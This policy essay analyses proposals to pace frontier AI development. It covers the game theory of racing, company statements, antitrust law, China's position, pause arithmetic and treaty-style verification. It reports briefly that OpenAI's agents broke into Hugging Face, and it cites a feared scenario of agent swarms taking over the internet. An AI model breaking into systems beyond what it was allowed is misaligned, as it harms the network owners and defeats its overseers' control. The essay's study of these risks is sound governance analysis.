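Rivals that face this choice repeatedly can also agree to pause on the understanding that if one cheats, the other will go back to racing for good. A side that cheats then gets 4 once and 1 in every later round, instead of 3 each time. With these numbers, pausing is worthwhile as long as each side values the next round at least a third as much as the present one. A round lasts as long as it takes to notice the cheating. The arrangement fails if cheating stays hidden, or if one round's lead is enough to win for good,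 as some people expect once AI can do most AI research.

### What the companies asked for and what they did

Employees of the leading companies described much the same trap in July 2026. In their statement, *Pacing the Frontier*, they acknowledged "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development and asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for pacing automated AI development. The statement had 1,134 signatories on 28 July (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*). They included Amodei, OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki, Meta's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao, and Google's head of AI safety, Anca Dragan. Anthropic and OpenAI also endorsed the statement as companies.

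The signatories wanted governments to have the option of slowing development later, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet. A developer in the game who prefers a payoff of 3 to a payoff of 1 should welcome a penalty that applies to everyone, so the request makes sense even for people who intend to keep racing until the penalty is imposed. However, signing required little of them and doesn't show how their companies would react to a real limit.

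Amodei went further on 12 September with *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which called for slower progress now. He gave two reasons: AI had been speeding up its own development since roughly the summer, and OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. He feared that in 6 to 12 months a swarm of agents that was more capable but behaved no better might take over the entire internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

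In 2023, Amodei thought a slowdown made little sense because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous AI. The essay compares this to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models are much more informative, and he believes that even an extra year or two of alignment research before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk.

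Each of the essay's three steps requires more cooperation than the last. First, a company can admit embedded evaluators on its own. Next, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government help where the law hinders such agreements. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, all responded favourably the same day. According to White's *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development*, Hassabis called the direction correct but thought parts of the plan needed more work. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, supported independent evaluators but was more sceptical of the rest, and warned against leaving control to "a handful of entities". OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said in Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI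 Says It’s Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026) that the company had already been talking to Anthropic and Google about safety for several weeks.

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes serious harm more likely, but points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. A joint slowdown suits the leader better than its challengers. Karpf objects to letting the industry pace itself, and that objection applies much less to limits set by a government.

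Since September, the companies have mostly taken steps that each could take alone. OpenAI paused some training, while Anthropic delayed its next training run by six weeks and began working with embedded evaluators. The commitment that six companies signed at the White House on 29 September covers internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. It sets no shared limit on how fast the companies develop AI. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the White House was considering whether to give the commitment legal force.

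In November Amodei proposed a law that would include "speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement", meaning limits on how far AI may take over building its successors. OpenAI's leaders proposed common limits at the end of that month, but Anthropic and OpenAI still disagree about what to measure. This record fits the game's prediction for developers who sincerely want a joint slowdown but cannot enforce one, though it is also what one would expect from developers who never intended to give up much.

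### Whether antitrust law stands in the way

Six days after Amodei's essay, four paying users of AI models sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's company, now called SpaceXAI. The plaintiffs argue that the executives' public exchange on 12 September amounted to an illegal deal that would leave subscribers with less for their money (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). They want to represent paid subscribers across the country. They don't object to a company slowing down on its own, or to companies asking the government for rules or an exemption.

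The Sherman Act prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, which can include agreements to hold back a technology. In 1969 the Justice Department settled a case in which it had accused the big American carmakers of conspiring to delay pollution controls. A safety motive may not protect such an agreement. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had forbidden its members to bid against one another on price, which the society said would lead to unsafe engineering. The Court rejected the argument that competition itself was dangerous. AI companies that agreed to slow development because racing is dangerous would be making a similar argument.

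The plaintiffs still have to prove an agreement. Four executives praising the same idea in public may not be enough, but a court could be more interested in the earlier private talks. Plaintiffs who win an antitrust case can recover three times their losses.

Amodei had asked for "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", while Altman said OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption before starting work. Both may be right, because companies can probably share test methods and incident warnings under existing law, but a promise to delay better products is much riskier. Miller, a lawyer at the firm V&E, argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that companies have more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests. For example, they can ask the Justice Department to say in advance whether it would challenge a plan. A favourable answer would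 not stop a private lawsuit like the one in September.

The companies have persuaded few people in Washington to give them more protection from antitrust law. Senators had at one stage secured a narrow exemption in the annual defense bill, according to Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*. But Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, said there was "no world" in which he would agree to one. Andrew Ferguson, the chair of the Federal Trade Commission, doubted the sincerity of companies that wanted both more regulation and an exemption, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. The administration later called the request "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, and Hanley and Rao (2026) call it a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*.

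These suspicions are reasonable, since an exemption broad enough to cover limits on progress could also protect deals that have nothing to do with safety. But antitrust law is an obstacle only to private agreements. If Congress limits the pace of development, each company can comply without promising its competitors anything. The legal difficulty is therefore a reason for the government to set the limit itself.

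### How far behind Chinese developers are

Congress cannot limit how fast developers in China advance, so the size of the American lead matters. In late October, the strongest Chinese model was about a dozen points behind the leaders on the Artificial Analysis index, but that gap is hard to convert into time. Epoch AI combined many tests and calculated in January 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to fourteen months.

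The true gap could be wider or narrower, because these figures leave out unreleased models in both countries. The gap also varies by ability, and there was no lead on the narrow task that had alarmed officials about Fable.

### What China's government wants and can do

China's government publicly rejected the call to slow down. According to White, foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun accused American organisations of "fearmongering" and said China had no plans to slow its own development. Developers and countries that are behind have good reason to distrust a proposal that would keep them behind.

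But Chinese officials do see risks in AI. In the same month, the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, described it as a possible threat to the Communist Party, partly because of cyberattacks. At a summit in Washington, Xi Jinping said that AI must develop under human control, while President Trump has repeatedly dismissed fears that it could threaten humanity, according to *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026). In the version of the game where racing is dangerous, each side will pause willingly only if it believes in the danger. Judging by public statements alone, Washington is at least as much of an obstacle to a pause as Beijing.

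China could probably stop its AI developers faster than the United States could stop its own. Chinese regulators suspended Ant's share sale within days and had little to fear from the courts. Since August 2023, China has also required companies to pass a security assessment and register many generative AI services before offering them to the public. American law gives regulators no such say before release. Chinese officials designed the system largely to control what chatbots tell users, so it does not show that they can judge whether a training run is dangerous.

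On 16 October, China's commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, some of which involve models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft covers deploying restricted models overseas but not using them through a website or app. This is almost the reverse of the June order against Fable. The draft exempts technology that is already public and promises simpler licences for open-source exports. Until the final list takes effect, exporters must register in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

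The proposed controls would not slow training runs inside China. They might make a later agreement easier to enforce, because officials would learn more about what their companies have. They also suggest that Beijing will accept some loss of business to keep control of the technology. Its reluctance to restrict open-source releases is a bigger problem for a pause.

### How long the United States could pause alone

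Suppose American developers are L months ahead and Chinese developers continue at their usual speed. If the Americans stop, the Chinese catch up in L months. If the Americans slow to a fraction r of their previous speed, the Chinese catch up in L/(1 − r) months.

| American speed | Time to catch up with a 4-month lead | With a 7-month lead | With a 14-month lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full stop | 4 months | 7 months | 14 months |
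| Half speed | 8 months | 14 months | 28 months |
| Three-quarters speed | 16 months | 28 months | 56 months |

A government can use up its developers' lead quickly with a pause or gradually by slowing development, and the total delay is the same at any speed. If American developers have a seven-month lead and work at half speed, they take 14 months to make seven months of progress, so they reach that point seven months later than they would have at full speed. A full stop for seven months delays them by the same amount.

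An American pause could change how fast Chinese developers progress. They learn partly from American models, so they could slow down once those models stopped improving. But they could speed up if researchers, investors and chips moved to China. The US government has some influence over this because it can tighten chip export controls. Amodei wants to keep those controls while seeking an agreement with China. Keeping them would protect the American lead, but it would also give Beijing more reason to think that protecting that lead is the goal.

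Seven months is well short of the year or two that Amodei hopes for. But OpenAI needed only about two months to work out what its agents had been doing, so a government could use seven months to finish an investigation, repair safeguards or negotiate.

If Chinese developers can reach the same level without American help, a pause by the United States alone would delay the first dangerous model by no more than the original American lead, however long the pause lasted. A Chinese company would then have the model. During the first few months of a pause, the United States would still be ahead, and American developers could resume work if China had not joined by then. Barnett is right that a state slowing down alone risks falling behind, but the risk depends on how long the pause lasts.

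### What Washington, Beijing and the UN have agreed

When Xi visited Washington in September, the US and China agreed to open a channel for reporting AI incidents and hold regular talks on AI, with the next scheduled for November. ChinaTechNews's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes closely matching statements from both governments, though the White House calls the technology "super intelligence" because Trump dislikes the word "artificial". ABC News' *China and the US agree* (2026) reported that they also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications.

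Neither country promised to limit the AI it builds. The channel could still help if American AI agents broke into a Chinese network, as OpenAI's broke into Hugging Face. Without a quick explanation, Chinese officials might mistake an accident for an attack. In November 2024, President Biden and Xi reached a similarly narrow understanding that people, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Such agreements are easier to reach because neither side gives up a commercial or military advantage.

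The United Nations General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI in 2025 and appointed its 40 members in February 2026, over American objections. According to Rosenbacke and colleagues, the panel warned in its September report on the OpenAI incident that stopping one incident is no assurance that people can control more capable systems. Its findings could help governments agree on how serious the danger is. But the panel cannot inspect a data centre or order anyone to stop, and its work excludes military AI.

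### How states could check each other

An agreement to pause would need some way for each country to check that the other is complying. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Mauricio Baker and colleagues (2025) describe six largely independent methods for verifying compliance with rules on AI development that uses thousands of advanced chips. One relies on security features built into the chips, two use separate monitoring devices attached to the chips, and three rely on people, such as whistleblowers. A country that cheated would have to defeat all six at once, so no single method has to be perfect.

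Inspectors can monitor a company without seeing everything it does. A data centre could keep a sealed record of its work, and inspectors would test the record by repeating small, randomly chosen parts of the work on computers that both countries trust. The seal would prevent the owner from changing the record after learning which parts the inspectors had chosen.

Random checks of a small share of chips can reveal banned training, but only at sites inspectors know about. Suppose a developer secretly uses 1,000 of a site's 100,000 chips for banned training. If inspectors choose 300 chips at random and can tell what each has been used for, they have about a 95% chance of catching at least one of the 1,000.

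Hidden sites are therefore the harder problem, even for a country with nothing to hide. Barnett notes that such a country must prove to its rival that it has no large stock of untracked chips, even though some chips may be in military buildings that it does not want foreigners to enter. Proving that it has no secret research programme is difficult for the same reason. But few people can advance the frontier, so a government that recruited many of them for a secret project would have trouble hiding their absence from public work.

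When Baker and colleagues wrote their plan in July 2025, many of the devices in it did not yet exist or had not been tested against a determined cheat. For now, an agreement would have to depend mostly on human inspectors and switched-off data centers. Baker and colleagues also warn that a monitoring system needs protections against abuse and concentrated power.

Rival states have let each other's inspectors in before. In the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to destroy all their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. They had destroyed nearly 2,700 by June 1991. Each side declared its sites and accepted inspections at short notice. American inspectors also kept a permanent watch outside a missile factory at Votkinsk, and Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah.

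The monitoring at Votkinsk is the most useful part of the comparison. The factory was still making a permitted long-range missile, part of which closely resembled a banned one. Inspectors examined what came out of the gate, using imaging equipment to look into containers, so they did not need to see everything inside the factory. Inspectors at a chip factory could similarly count the chips leaving it without learning how the factory makes them.

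| | Missile treaty of 1987 | Pause on frontier training |
|---|---|---|
| What inspectors look for | Large objects they can count | A forbidden use of chips that owners may keep |
| How a cheat gets more | By building another missile | By copying weights, or finding a better algorithm |
| Who owns it | Two governments | Mostly private companies with trade secrets |
| What each side gives up | One class of weapon, while keeping its long-range missiles | Progress in a technology both consider vital |
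| Time available to negotiate | Six years from the first talks to the signature | Possibly much less, as training becomes cheaper |

The comparison with nuclear arms control fails most seriously on the consequences of cheating. A country that secretly kept ten missiles still had ten a year later, and its rival could deter it with thousands of other nuclear weapons. But a country could use a secretly trained dangerous model to build a better one, so inspectors would have to find the cheating within months, perhaps less.

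The end of the treaty shows how slowly states can respond to a suspected violation. The right to inspect expired in 2001, as planned. In 2014 the United States publicly accused Russia of having tested a banned cruise missile, but it did not withdraw from the treaty until 2019. If the computing needed for a given ability falls tenfold a year, as Epoch AI estimates, any limit on compute would stop being effective before a five-year dispute over a suspected training run ended.

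A pause on AI training could be easier to enforce than the missile treaty because neither the United States nor China can yet make the best AI chips entirely by itself, whereas the Soviet Union could build missiles without American parts. No court can fine either country for racing, but the Netherlands, Taiwan and South Korea could refuse to supply chips, memory or chipmaking machines to one that cheated. That threat might be enough to deter cheating, though a cutoff would do little about the chips the country already had.
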